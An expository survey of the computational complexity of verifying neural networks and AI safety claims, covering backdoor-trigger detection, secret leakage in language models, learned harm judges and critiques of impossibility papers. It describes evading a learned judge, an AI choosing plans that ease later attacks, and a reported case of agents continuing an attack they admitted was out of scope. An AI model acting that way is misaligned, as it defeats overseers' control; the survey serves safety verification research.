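Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, built a task of this kind for "statistical query" algorithms. Such an algorithm queries averages over the data instead of individual examples, and each answer has a small error. Many learning methods fit this model, including stochastic gradient descent, though nearest-neighbour classification does not. In their task, a simple linear rule classifies the data but fails under small changes. A robust rule exists, but it relies on a hidden set of directions in which averages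 over the data are almost the same as for a Gaussian. Finding the robust rule takes exponentially many queries, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small.

If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner with unlimited time can find a good one from a number of examples roughly proportional to log N, so the obstacle is computation rather than the amount of data. Computational hardness therefore hinders the defender in this task, not the attacker as in the signature task.

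Garg and colleagues also show that their gap cannot exist without hard problems in NP. Suppose the learner and the data source are efficient, and unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones. For a random input x, a logical formula can express that some allowed change to x fools the classifier. If unlimited attackers succeed half the time and efficient ones a tenth of the time, about 500 of 1,000 such formulas are satisfiable, but efficient solvers can satisfy only about 100 if they treat each one separately. Satisfying at least 300 of them is then almost always possible but noticeably hard. Combining many of these tasks gives formulas that are almost certainly satisfiable but that efficient solvers have a negligible chance of satisfying.

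### Why these searches are not total

Neither guarantee gives a TFNP problem, because the theorems allow rare exceptions, so the search is not total. For example, all the output weights in a random ReLU network with one hidden layer might be positive. The output is then never negative, so no change to an input with a positive output can flip the output's sign. If the network has k hidden units and the signs of the output weights are random, this happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

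In the signature task, every genuine public key has a valid signature for every message, but a string that only looks like a key may have none. The search is therefore a promise problem. The data source could prove a key is genuine by revealing the random bits that produced it, but those bits would also reveal the secret key, and anyone could then sign the altered input.

Hubáček, Naor and Yogev (2016) discuss the general form of this difficulty in *The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness*. Even if a sampler produces only solvable instances, the search problem is not in TFNP when nobody can check that an instance came from the sampler. They solve this by making the sampler's random bits public. This works when the problem stays hard for someone who sees the bits, as random satisfiability problems do if they are hard on average.

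Their main theorem starts from any NP problem that is hard on average and uses the fixed bit patterns described earlier to give every instance a solution. In one version, the checker receives suitable patterns as advice for each input length, and no further assumption is needed. In the other, the patterns can be found efficiently, assuming that some function computable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits have access to answers to questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that …?". The assumption has this form because testing a choice of patterns means checking whether, for every seed, there is a witness.

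The hard total problem that results is a new one. The theorem does not make the original search for an adversarial example total.

### Searching when the solution is promised

*Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* calls a search problem "promise-true" if its sampler produces only solvable instances, and describes two natural ways to obtain one. The first is to have the sampler create each instance together with a solution. The second signature task works this way, since whoever generates the keys can sign x and so knows the adversarial example. Hard problems of this kind exist exactly when one-way functions do. The other way is to use a TFNP problem, such as finding a collision in a compressing layer. The sampler then needs no private knowledge.

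A strong form of average-case hardness in NP implies that either one-way functions exist or TFNP has a problem that is hard on average. In both cases there is a hard promise-true problem. In *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles*, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam explain in terms of theorems that if NP is hard on average, some efficient sampler produces only true statements whose proofs no efficient algorithm can find. A small gap remains because the theorem assumes hardness at almost all input lengths but proves it only at infinitely many.

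The proof uses a game in which a challenger sends many random instances and a solver must return witnesses for at least a third of them. A solver with unlimited time almost always wins, and an extra round of messages lets it win every time. A standard transformation then removes the extra round, and the game stays hard for efficient solvers if one-way functions do not exist. Every random challenge then has a winning answer that is easy to check, so finding one is a TFNP problem.

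Building a hard total problem directly from one-way functions is more difficult. *One-Way Functions vs. TFNP* (Folwarczný, Göös and colleagues, 2024) studies whether an algorithm could invert a one-way function by calling a solver for total problems. A simple trick would work if the solver always returned the alphabetically first solution, but a TFNP solver may return any solution. The trick is to modify a circuit, which may or may not be satisfiable, so that it also accepts the string of all ones. The new circuit always has a solution, and the alphabetically first one also satisfies the original circuit whenever the original has a solution other than all ones. If the solver returns all ones, its answer reveals nothing about the original circuit.

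Folwarczný and colleagues prove that, in a black-box setting, an algorithm cannot invert the function if it calls the solver only once and does not evaluate the function beforehand. No one has yet ruled out algorithms that make more calls or evaluate the function first. The result is therefore partial evidence that private knowledge of a solution is not enough to produce a hard total problem.

### Hardness with a shared random function

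Nobody has shown that one-way functions alone make any of the standard classes within TFNP hard, even in the worst case. In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) study the setting where everyone can query the same random function, an idealised version of a cryptographic hash function. A random function is collision-resistant as well as one-way, so researchers already knew that PPP and PWPP are hard on average in this setting. A more elaborate construction had shown the same for PLS.

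Fleming and colleagues prove that PPAD is hard on average in this setting too. An efficient sampler produces instances that any solver making polynomially many queries solves with only negligible probability. Combined with the result for PLS, this makes PPAD ∩ PLS hard on average. That class contains the problem of finding points where gradient descent stops.

A still smaller class, UEoPL, concerns searches along a single path. It differs in that, for any efficient sampler of its instances, some solver succeeds with probability at least ⅔ using polynomially many queries. The solver may take exponential time to compute between queries, so UEoPL can still be hard for efficient algorithms. It is hard on average in this setting if counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is.

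These are black-box results. If a concrete hash function replaced the random one, the reductions described earlier would turn the PPAD instances into ReLU networks whose fixed points might be hard to find, but the proof would no longer apply.

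## Properties whose witnesses are too hard to check

A counterexample to an ordinary safety claim is a good witness because it is short and can be checked by running the network once. For some other properties, checking even a short witness requires a search over every input, or the witness has no short exact description. Claims about how often a network fails raise a different problem, because no single input settles them.

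### Backdoor triggers

Someone who supplies training data can plant a backdoor in a network. The network behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels in one corner, and it assigns every input with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. In Wurm's version of the detection problem, an instance consists of a network, an input region, a target class, the positions of a patch and a finite list of values that each position can take. The question is whether some way of filling the patch makes the network assign every input in the region to the target class.

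A trigger is short, since it lists one value per position. Checking it means confirming that the network assigns every input carrying the trigger to the target class, which is a coNP question. Asking whether such a trigger exists therefore has the form "is there an x such that for all y", which places the problem in Σ₂, part of the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP form the first level, and each further alternation between "there is" and "for all" adds a level.

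Wurm proves that trigger detection is Σ₂-complete. The reduction starts from the Σ₂-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment to variables u makes a 3-SAT formula φ false for every assignment to the remaining variables v. If φ has m clauses, the network has one output that counts the true clauses and a second output, representing the target class, that is fixed at m − ½. The patch covers the inputs for u, each of which can be 0 or 1. A filled patch is a trigger exactly when the count stays below m − ½ for every v, which means that no v satisfies φ.

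For example, let φ be (u ∨ v) ∧ (u ∨ ¬v), with a patch that covers only u. If u = 0, one clause needs v and the other needs ¬v, so the count never exceeds 1. The target output is 1.5, which is always larger, so 0 is a trigger. If u = 1, both clauses are true and the count is 2, which is larger than 1.5, so 1 is not a trigger.

Suppose a scanner could settle every instance with polynomially many calls to a complete verifier. Trigger detection would then be in Pᴺᴾ, the class of questions a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with an NP solver. Every Σ₂ question reduces to trigger detection, so Pᴺᴾ would contain all of Σ₂. An algorithm can swap its final "yes" and "no", so Pᴺᴾ would also contain every question of the form "for all x, is there a y". Adding more alternations of "for all" and "there is" would give no new problems, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to Pᴺᴾ, which few theorists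 expect.

This argument does not rule out scanners that make exponentially many calls, which may be feasible for a tiny patch. A 3 × 3 patch of black or white pixels can be filled in only 512 ways, but with 256 grey levels there are about 5 × 10²¹.

Some scanners use gradients to search for a trigger and let the patch take any real value. In Wurm's network, a patch value of ½ makes a variable and its negation both false. The formula u ∨ ¬u is always true, so neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger, but ½ looks like a trigger because it brings the count down to 0. Wurm suggests this could explain why gradient-based scanners report triggers that nobody planted, but he does not test this on trained networks. It is open whether detection with real-valued patches is Σ₂-complete.

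An 8-bit pixel can come very close to ½, which would break the reduction. Making the first layer steeper fixes this, because each patch input then switches from false to true between the neighbouring values 127/255 and 128/255. Detection is therefore Σ₂-complete for 8-bit patches as well.

### Other properties that compare inputs or networks

Linear equations and inequalities can describe the whole computation of a ReLU network with fixed weights. Wurm combines this with a 1985 theorem by Sontag, which uses the order of the quantifiers in a statement about linear conditions to determine its level in the polynomial hierarchy.

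Some properties compare two inputs but can be stated using only "for all" quantifiers. A network is monotone in one of its inputs if raising that input never lowers the output. Regulators require this of some credit scores. Running the network twice is enough to check a violation, so testing monotonicity is in coNP, and it is also coNP-complete. The same is true of testing counterfactual fairness, which means that switching a protected attribute never changes the classification, and non-interference, which means that the secret part of the input never affects the output.

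Exact non-interference is too strict for most trained networks, because even a tiny dependence on the secret violates it. Wurm's alternative takes two populations of inputs and requires that, for every input in either population, there is an input in the other with nearly the same output. Adding "there is" after "for every" moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, although nobody has proved that it is complete there. A simpler relaxation requires only that changing the secret inputs never moves an output by more than δ. This stays in coNP, because a violation is again a pair of inputs that we can check by running the network twice.

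Repairing a model also involves an alternation, because one change has to work for every input. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study language models that might reveal a secret. They ask whether some change to the model preserves its answers to a list of harmless prompts and prevents leaks on every prompt up to a given length. For general polynomial-time models, this problem is Σ₂-complete. If engineers choose from an explicit list of changes, it is only coNP-complete, because a short witness that no change works consists of one failure for each, either a prompt that still leaks or a harmless prompt whose answer is not preserved. A trusted filter that replaces leaking outputs with a fixed safe one avoids the search, but it catches only the leaks that its test recognises.

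### Outputs that no input produces

Total search problems exist at the second level too. If a network has more output bits than input bits, the claim "the network never outputs y" must be true for some output string y. Finding such a y is the range avoidance problem, which *Total Functions in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Kleinberg, Korten and colleagues, 2021) introduced for Boolean circuits. The results also apply to ReLU networks with binary inputs, since these can reproduce any Boolean circuit.

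A network with inputs a and b and outputs a, b and ReLU(a + b − 1) produces 000, 010, 100 and 111, and misses the other four strings. We can find the missing strings here by listing every output, but that is infeasible with 300 input bits, and no general shortcut is known. We can confirm a collision by running a network twice, but confirming that a string is missing means ruling out every input, which is coNP-complete in general. If every output bit of a network is 1 when the input satisfies a formula and 0 otherwise, the network misses 11…1 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

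Kleinberg and colleagues show by a reduction from SAT that range avoidance is NP-hard when there is only one more possible output than there are inputs. The reduction takes a formula that the all-true assignment does not satisfy and builds a circuit whose inputs are all the other assignments. The circuit maps each satisfying assignment to 11…1 and every other assignment to itself. For the formula a ∧ ¬b, it maps 00 to 00, 01 to 01 and 10 to 11. The only string the circuit never outputs is 10, which is the satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the only such string is 11…1. NP-hardness of a TFNP problem would imply that NP = coNP, but this result does not, because solutions to range avoidance are not easy to check.

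With one extra output bit, the network misses at least half of all output strings, so a random string is a solution with probability at least ½. With 100 extra bits, a random guess is wrong with probability below 10⁻³⁰, and an NP solver can check it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Ghentiyala, Li and Stephens-Davidowitz proved a result that strongly suggests this version is not NP-hard.

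The main open question is how to find a missing string without randomness. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) describes evidence from cryptography that no efficient deterministic algorithm exists. It is also unknown whether an efficient deterministic algorithm exists that uses an NP solver. *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (2025) reports Korten's proof that one exists exactly when some problem solvable in exponential time with an NP solver requires exponentially large circuits. The best proven lower bound for such problems is only about 3.1n gates for n input bits.

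The connection comes from a circuit that takes the description of a small circuit as input and outputs that small circuit's truth table, the list of its answers on all inputs. Any string of the same length that the first circuit never outputs is the truth table of a function that no small circuit computes. *The Hardest Explicit Construction* (2021) shows that circuits with up to about N/(2 log N) gates can be described in fewer than N bits, so there is at least one truth table of length N that the first circuit never outputs.

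*Provably Total Functions in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, by Fleming, Imrek and Marciot, describes TFNP as the first layer of a hierarchy of total search problems and notes that researchers know very little about how problems in the higher layers are related.

### Weights that are not known exactly

Radiation or an attacker can change a network's weights by flipping bits in memory, and chips that store weights as analogue quantities reproduce them only approximately. A safety analyst might therefore give each weight a tolerance and ask whether some choice of weights within these tolerances produces an unsafe output on some allowed input.

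With fixed weights, this question is easy for a network of identity units, which pass on their weighted sums unchanged. The network is then an affine map, so a linear program gives the answer. If the weights are unknown too, each layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, so the conditions become polynomial equations. Wurm proves that the question is then complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, and most theorists believe it differs from both.

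The reduction starts from equations of the forms x + y = z and x·y = 1, with every variable between ½ and 2. Each variable becomes an uncertain weight on a link from an input fixed at 1, so the unit at the other end takes that weight as its value. To express x·y = 1, the network uses another uncertain weight, q, on two links. The link from the unit for x gives q·x, and the link from the fixed input gives q. An output is unsafe only if q = y and q·x = 1. It must also satisfy each equation x + y = z, which is a linear condition on the outputs. Some weights within their tolerances therefore give an unsafe output exactly when the equations have a solution.

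Suppose the equations are x·y = 1, z·z = 1 and y + z = x. Since z is positive, it must be 1, so x = 1 + 1/x. The only solution between ½ and 2 is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The only fault that produces an unsafe output sets one of the weights to exactly this number, which cannot be written as a fraction or a finite decimal.

We can still describe the golden ratio briefly as the positive solution of x² = x + 1. With many unknowns, such descriptions may become too long to write down. Rational solutions can also be extremely long. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, squaring again gives 0.6561, and the number of decimal places doubles each time. After 30 squarings there are more than a billion, yet 30 short equations define the number, and the construction above can express each squaring. Some other kind of witness might always be short and easy to check, but that would mean NP = ∃ℝ.

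Tighter tolerances don't remove the worst-case hardness. Wurm's theorem holds even if the tolerances shrink as any fixed power of the number of weights. It requires some weights to appear on two links, as in convolutional networks, which use each stored weight many times. The complexity is open if every link has its own weight, or if only one weight is uncertain.

The problem's complexity also depends on the type of hardware. If each faulty weight must take one of finitely many stored values, a short derivation shows that the problem is in NP. The witness lists the faulty weights and the active units, and a linear program finds the input. The ∃ℝ result therefore applies more directly to analogue chips than to bit flips in digital memory.

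*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some weights bring the training error below a threshold, even with identity units and one hidden layer. The proof uses specially designed patterns of connections, but *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. With one output, the problem is in NP. These results concern exact solutions. Bertschinger and colleagues knew of no proof that approximate training is in NP, although solutions with fewer digits often exist.

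### Smooth activation functions

Unsafe ReLU networks with fixed weights always have a short rational counterexample, but networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), are not guaranteed to have one. Wurm reports that reachability is ∃ℝ-hard for the usual sigmoidal functions and for every polynomial activation of degree 2 or more. Testing monotonicity or counterfactual fairness for these networks is therefore at least as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations has no real solution.

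For sigmoid networks, it is unclear whether the problem belongs to ∃ℝ, because the sigmoid contains an exponential. Abrahamsen and colleagues raise the same difficulty for training and point out that exact questions about such functions can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers all of them correctly.

Requiring a margin makes the witness short again. Suppose the network is Lipschitz with constant L and some input violates the output condition by at least η. Rounding that input to a grid with spacing η/L changes the output by less than η, so the rounded input is still a counterexample. If L = 2²⁰, η = 0.01 and each input lies between 0 and 1, about 27 bits per input are enough. A checker can compute the sigmoids to enough digits to confirm a violation that still has some margin. It may be unable to settle a claim that holds or fails by an arbitrarily small amount.

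### How often a network fails

Few networks never fail, so engineers often ask only that a network fail rarely. One bad input does not refute the claim that a network fails on at most half of its binary inputs. A list of bad inputs that included more than half of all inputs would refute it, but the list would be exponentially long in the number of input bits.

The class #P consists of problems that ask for the number of witnesses to an NP question, such as the number of satisfying assignments of a formula. In Wurm's clause-counting network, the binary inputs that violate the claim "output at most m − 1" are exactly the satisfying assignments, so counting them is #P-complete. Six of the eight possible assignments satisfy the earlier formula (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), so its network violates the claim on three-quarters of the binary inputs.

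The related class PP consists of problems of deciding whether more than half of the possible witnesses are valid. Bournez and colleagues prove #P- and PP-completeness for counting in networks of width 3 when the single input must encode a truth assignment. It is open whether these results extend to all inputs between 0 and 1.

Random sampling works well for estimating a failure rate to a fixed absolute accuracy. About 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But to support a claim that fewer than one input in a million fails, we would need about three million tests without a failure.

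*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a program that estimates the number of bad inputs accurately relative to the true count, however small that count is. The paper shows that no efficient randomised method can always provide such estimates unless NP = RP, which would make every NP problem solvable by fast randomised algorithms. NPAQ therefore uses a SAT solver. It randomly divides the bad inputs into groups, counts those in one small group and scales up the result. It handles binarised networks, whose weights are +1 or −1 and whose units have two possible outputs. On 84 networks with about 6,000 to 51,000 parameters, it finished 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each.

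Counting also suits backdoors that work on most but not all inputs. Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to count the inputs on which a given trigger succeeds and found that the success rate on test images could differ greatly from the rate over all inputs with the trigger.

### The probability of leaking a secret

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a leak on some runs but not others. Feng and Stiller represent this randomness as a string of r random bits. The leak probability of a prompt is the fraction of the 2ʳ strings for which the model reveals the secret. They limit the lengths of prompts and outputs and assume that a fast test recognises leaks.

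A prompt and one random string can prove that a leak is possible, and running the network on them once checks the proof. Deciding whether any leak exists is therefore in NP, and it is also NP-hard. But with 20 random bits, a single leaking run proves only that the prompt's leak probability is at least about one in a million. Refuting the claim that no prompt leaks with probability above ½ takes a prompt that does, and checking this witness requires counting the random strings that make it leak.

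Feng and Stiller prove that this check is PP-complete. Certifying every prompt is complete for coNPᴾᴾ, the class of "for all" questions where a polynomial-time checker can verify a counterexample with the help of a PP solver. Both results hold for every fixed rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

The check is easier if all the model's randomness comes from one final draw from a written-out table of probabilities. A checker can then add up the probabilities of the leaking outputs, so certification is in coNP. Adding up the table does not work if the model draws words at random and then uses them in later calculations, as it does in ordinary text generation.

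Another remedy is to promise a gap around the threshold, so that either some prompt leaks with probability above ⅔ or every prompt leaks with probability at most ⅓. We can then test a proposed prompt by running the model on it 54 times and checking whether it leaks on more than half of the runs, which gives the wrong answer at most 5% of the time. The prompt is a short witness again, but the checker is now randomised and we may not know whether the promise holds.

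Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited search can miss. They trained language models on fictitious 16-character secrets, then trained them to refuse to reveal those secrets. For each of 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model, they ran all 4,096 prompts from a fixed set. At least one prompt leaked the secret in 30 of the combinations. In those 30, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak about 41% of the time on average. The models always output their most likely next word, so the experiment tests how well a search covers the prompts, not the theorems about leak probabilities.

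Thirteen of the 30 cases had at most seven leaking prompts. If only one of the 4,096 prompts leaks, a random sample must contain 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of including it.

### Number formats and unlimited inputs

Deployed networks store numbers in a fixed number of bits. If the input is written out in full and the safety condition is quick to evaluate, a counterexample is still a short witness and the search stays in FNP. More expressive conditions can make verification harder. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification with fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specifications describe strings of bits. Unless NP = PSPACE, not every violation of such a specification has a short, easily checked witness.

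The way a program runs can affect its outputs too. Feng and Stiller ran their prompts both one at a time and in groups of eight. In 342 cases, a leak occurred with one method but not the other, and for one of the 48 combinations this changed whether any prompt leaked the secret. A certificate therefore has to specify how the program runs as well as the model's weights.

For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the difficulty also depends on how each part of the input influences the rest. Feng and Stiller study simplified transformers with a yes-or-no output and prompts of limited length. Certification takes polynomial time if every layer except the last combines only words within short enough stretches of the prompt, and one final attention head combines the results. With two layers that each combine words from across the whole prompt, certification is coNP-complete,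 even with one attention head per layer.

If there is no limit on how much a system can write, there may be no algorithm that decides whether it is safe. An agent that can write notes of any length and reread them can carry out any computer program step by step. It follows that, for any program, we can build an agent that runs it and takes a forbidden action if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that decided whether such agents ever take that action would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

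An unsafe agent of this kind still has a finite witness, its run up to the forbidden action, which anyone can replay. But no computable limit on the length of that run applies to every such agent. Safe agents cannot all have finite certificates that a program can check. If they did, we could decide whether any such agent is safe by trying every run and every possible certificate in turn, but this problem is undecidable.

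An actual model has a fixed context window and finite memory, so it has finitely many states. The halting argument therefore does not apply to it, and the question is decidable in principle. But a window of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contents, far too many to list. In 2025, Sälzer and colleagues studied the related question of whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input at all.

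The table compares these problems with ordinary reachability. Its last column gives the complexity class of the question in the first column, and "safe" answers belong to the complementary class.

| Question | Witness | Cost of checking it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any input break a linear condition? (ReLU) | An input | One run | NP-complete |
| Does any patch from a finite list of values act as a trigger? | A filled patch | A coNP question about all inputs | Σ₂-complete |
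| Which output string does the network never produce? | A string | A coNP question about all inputs | Total, at the second level |
| Do any weights within their tolerances give an unsafe output? | Real-valued weights and an input | Simple in exact real arithmetic, but the numbers may have no short description | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Does any input break a condition? (sigmoid) | A real-valued input | May require exact work with exponentials | ∃ℝ-hard; membership unclear |
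| On how many binary inputs does the network fail? | No short one known | Counting | #P-complete |
| Does any prompt ever leak the secret? | A prompt and random bits | One run | NP-complete |
| Does any prompt leak with probability above ½? | A prompt | A PP question about all random strings | NPᴾᴾ-complete |
| Does a fixed-width network violate a bit-string specification? | No short one known | Polynomial memory, possibly exponential time | PSPACE-complete |
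| Does an agent with unlimited memory ever take a forbidden action? | A finite run | Replaying a run of unlimited length | Undecidable |

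## Safety claims with no formal definition of harm

Harm and deception have no exact definitions, unlike backdoor triggers, leaked secrets and forbidden actions, which have them even where checking a witness is intractable. To search for a counterexample to the claim "this model never gives a harmful answer", we therefore need a substitute for a definition. In practice the substitute is a judge, either a person or a network trained on people's verdicts.

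### A judge in place of a definition

Let M be a language model that always outputs its most likely next word, and let J be a learned judge that scores each prompt and answer for harm. If we limit the length of prompts and answers, finding a prompt whose answer J scores above a threshold is a search problem in FNP, because one run of M and J checks any proposed prompt. A solution refutes the claim that J never scores M's answers above the threshold, but it doesn't necessarily refute the claim that M is never harmful.

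The difference matters most when harm is rare. Suppose M gives a harmful answer to one prompt in ten million, and J wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Among ten million random prompts, J flags about 1,000 harmless answers and perhaps one harmful answer, so almost all solutions to the search come from J's errors.

Missed harms matter when a system is optimised to get answers past the judge, J. If J misses one harmful answer in 1,000, a program that keeps generating harmful answers needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get one approved, and a gradient attack on J might need far fewer. Training a model against J can also lead it to produce harmful answers that J approves. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which optimising harder against a learned reward first improved performance on a more trusted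 measure and then reduced it.

People must agree on what counts as a mistake before they can say that a better judge makes fewer of them. Großmann separates choosing the values a system should follow from finding out what people want and what an action will cause. The values can also change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems. In one of his examples, a system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, and a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction later emerges. Whether the help was harmful depends on facts that nobody knew at the time.

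Deception is even harder to judge from an answer's text, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, lists what ARC's methods would need to align a powerful model. One requirement is a mathematically defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, even if it is too slow to compute. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

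Even a perfect judge leaves a risk, because it accepts any valid solution to a search problem. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls this the exploitable search problem. If many research plans are acceptable, an AI system could choose one that makes a later attack easier. Requiring the plan's text to have a particular hash value would leave fewer options, but the system could reword its preferred plan until the hash matched.

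### Four steps from a claim to a witness

A classical witness for a safety claim depends on four steps:

- **Explicit property:** a mathematical condition defines a violation.
- **Efficient check:** a polynomial-time program tests the condition on a proposed solution.
- **Sound check:** everything the program accepts really settles the claim.
- **Short witness:** a string of polynomial length passes the check whenever the answer calls for one.

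The table applies these steps to one claim about each type of system.

| Step | Classifier: "small changes to this image keep its label" | Language model: "no answer is harmful" | Agent: "no action leads to serious harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit property | Yes, linear inequalities | Only if a judge's verdict replaces harm | No, and harm depends on events outside the system |
| Efficient check | One run | One run of the model and the judge | Only for rules about recorded actions |
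| Sound check | Yes, apart from rounding | No, because the judge makes mistakes | No, because an action's effects may appear later |
| Short witness | Yes for a violation, but not always for safety unless NP = coNP | Yes for a violation of the judge's rule | Not guaranteed if the run has no length limit |

For the classifier, only the last step fails, and only for certificates of safety. For the language model, the first step fails, and adding a judge to fix it makes the third step fail. This problem doesn't arise for the classifier because the claim about it is narrow. The broader claim that it recognises stop signs also has no explicit definition.

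Some rules for agents are explicit too. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope but that it should continue. A list of permitted servers would define this violation exactly, and a log entry showing a connection to any other server would prove it.

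### What the impossibility papers prove

Several recent papers argue that general guarantees of AI safety are impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) starts with an informal argument that engineers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for complex behaviour. Teaching a model to be safe would take examples that cover all those rules, and producing the examples would require the list. Specifying safe behaviour is a real difficulty, but the argument does not prove that guarantees are impossible, because models can generalise from incomplete examples and some safety rules are easy to write down in full.

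Yao's theorem about verification assumes a formal definition of harm, which is missing according to the informal argument. A function H measures the harm of each output, and a policy is safe if H is zero for its output on every input. For systems flexible enough to compute arbitrary Boolean functions, deciding whether a policy is safe is coNP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks with linear output conditions. Yao extends the theorem to policies with an error rate of up to ε, but only when ε is smaller than the lowest possible non-zero error rate, so the policy still can't make any errors. For uniformly random 100-bit inputs, that lowest rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

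Yao also applies this barrier to a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, which the theorem does not cover for inputs of this length. By the sampling estimate given earlier, about three billion random tests without a failure would be enough, however long the inputs are. Running them takes a lot of computation but not exponential time, and the result applies only to the distribution that the tests come from.

Another of Yao's theorems states that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero in parameter space, so random weights would produce one with probability zero. A small example contradicts this. If each of the three parameters in the earlier network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) changes by up to 0.05, its output on the unit square is still at most 1.15. For the claim "output at most 1.2", the safe parameters therefore include a cube with sides of length 0.1, which has positive measure. In Yao's own experiment, 186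 of 50,000 random linear policies had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1%.

Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable system will search for inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to consider every input, which verification already does. But coNP-completeness concerns the networks that are hardest to verify, and a system's search for bad inputs does not make an easy network hard. Someone could still produce a hard network by deliberately hiding its behaviour, as in Yao's construction of a backdoor that depends on a secret cryptographic key.

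*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies mainly on undecidability. By Rice's theorem, if some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Trakhtenbrot's theorem gives a similar limit for finite systems, since no algorithm can list exactly the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure.

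Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite structure has a given property. So, as with the halting problem, neither theorem rules out verifying an actual model with fixed weights and finite memory, though the search may take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system could become many different structures, so a certificate for one is not enough.

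His theorem about self-modification considers a fixed update rule that makes some safe programs unsafe. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its safety status. This does not support his conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Suppose "safe" means always giving an output of at most 1, and the update replaces any output 1/t with 1/(t + 1), for each positive whole number t, and any output 0 with 2. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. A program that starts by always outputting 1 will always output ½ after one update, ⅓ after two, and so on, so it never stops changing but is provably always safe.

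Engineers could also run a new version only after a checker accepts a proof that it is safe. Every version that runs would then be safe, although the checker might reject safe versions that lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita treats such proof requirements as a sacrifice of generality, which is a drawback but does not make safety impossible to guarantee.

Großmann cites a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that predicting whether an action will cause harm is undecidable for sufficiently expressive systems. He also cites Ball and colleagues, who in 2026 constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. However, he says that general worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Narrow claims, such as those about the collision-avoidance networks or an agent's list of approved actions, remain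 open to verification. He adds that individually safe systems can cause harm together, so a certificate for each one might not cover the group.

### Explanations for surprising circuits

One proposed substitute for a certificate is a short, checkable explanation that need not be a proof. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if mathematics seems to contain an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman turns this principle into a conjecture about circuits.

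The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and they are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output. The chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit clearly has property P, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

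The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker V meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation.

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. To see why, take a formula with n variables and a circuit with inputs x, y and z of n bits each. The circuit leaves its input unchanged if x satisfies the formula, and otherwise flips every bit of z. It has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The actual conjecture need not imply NP = coNP, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property.

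These errors also arise in easily described cases, such as circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest with no visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, about 37% of these circuits have the property by chance. Neyman expects that V would have to accept all of them based on the first n bits, including the 63% that lack the property. An accepted explanation is therefore evidence that a circuit is unusual, but it does not rule out a violation.

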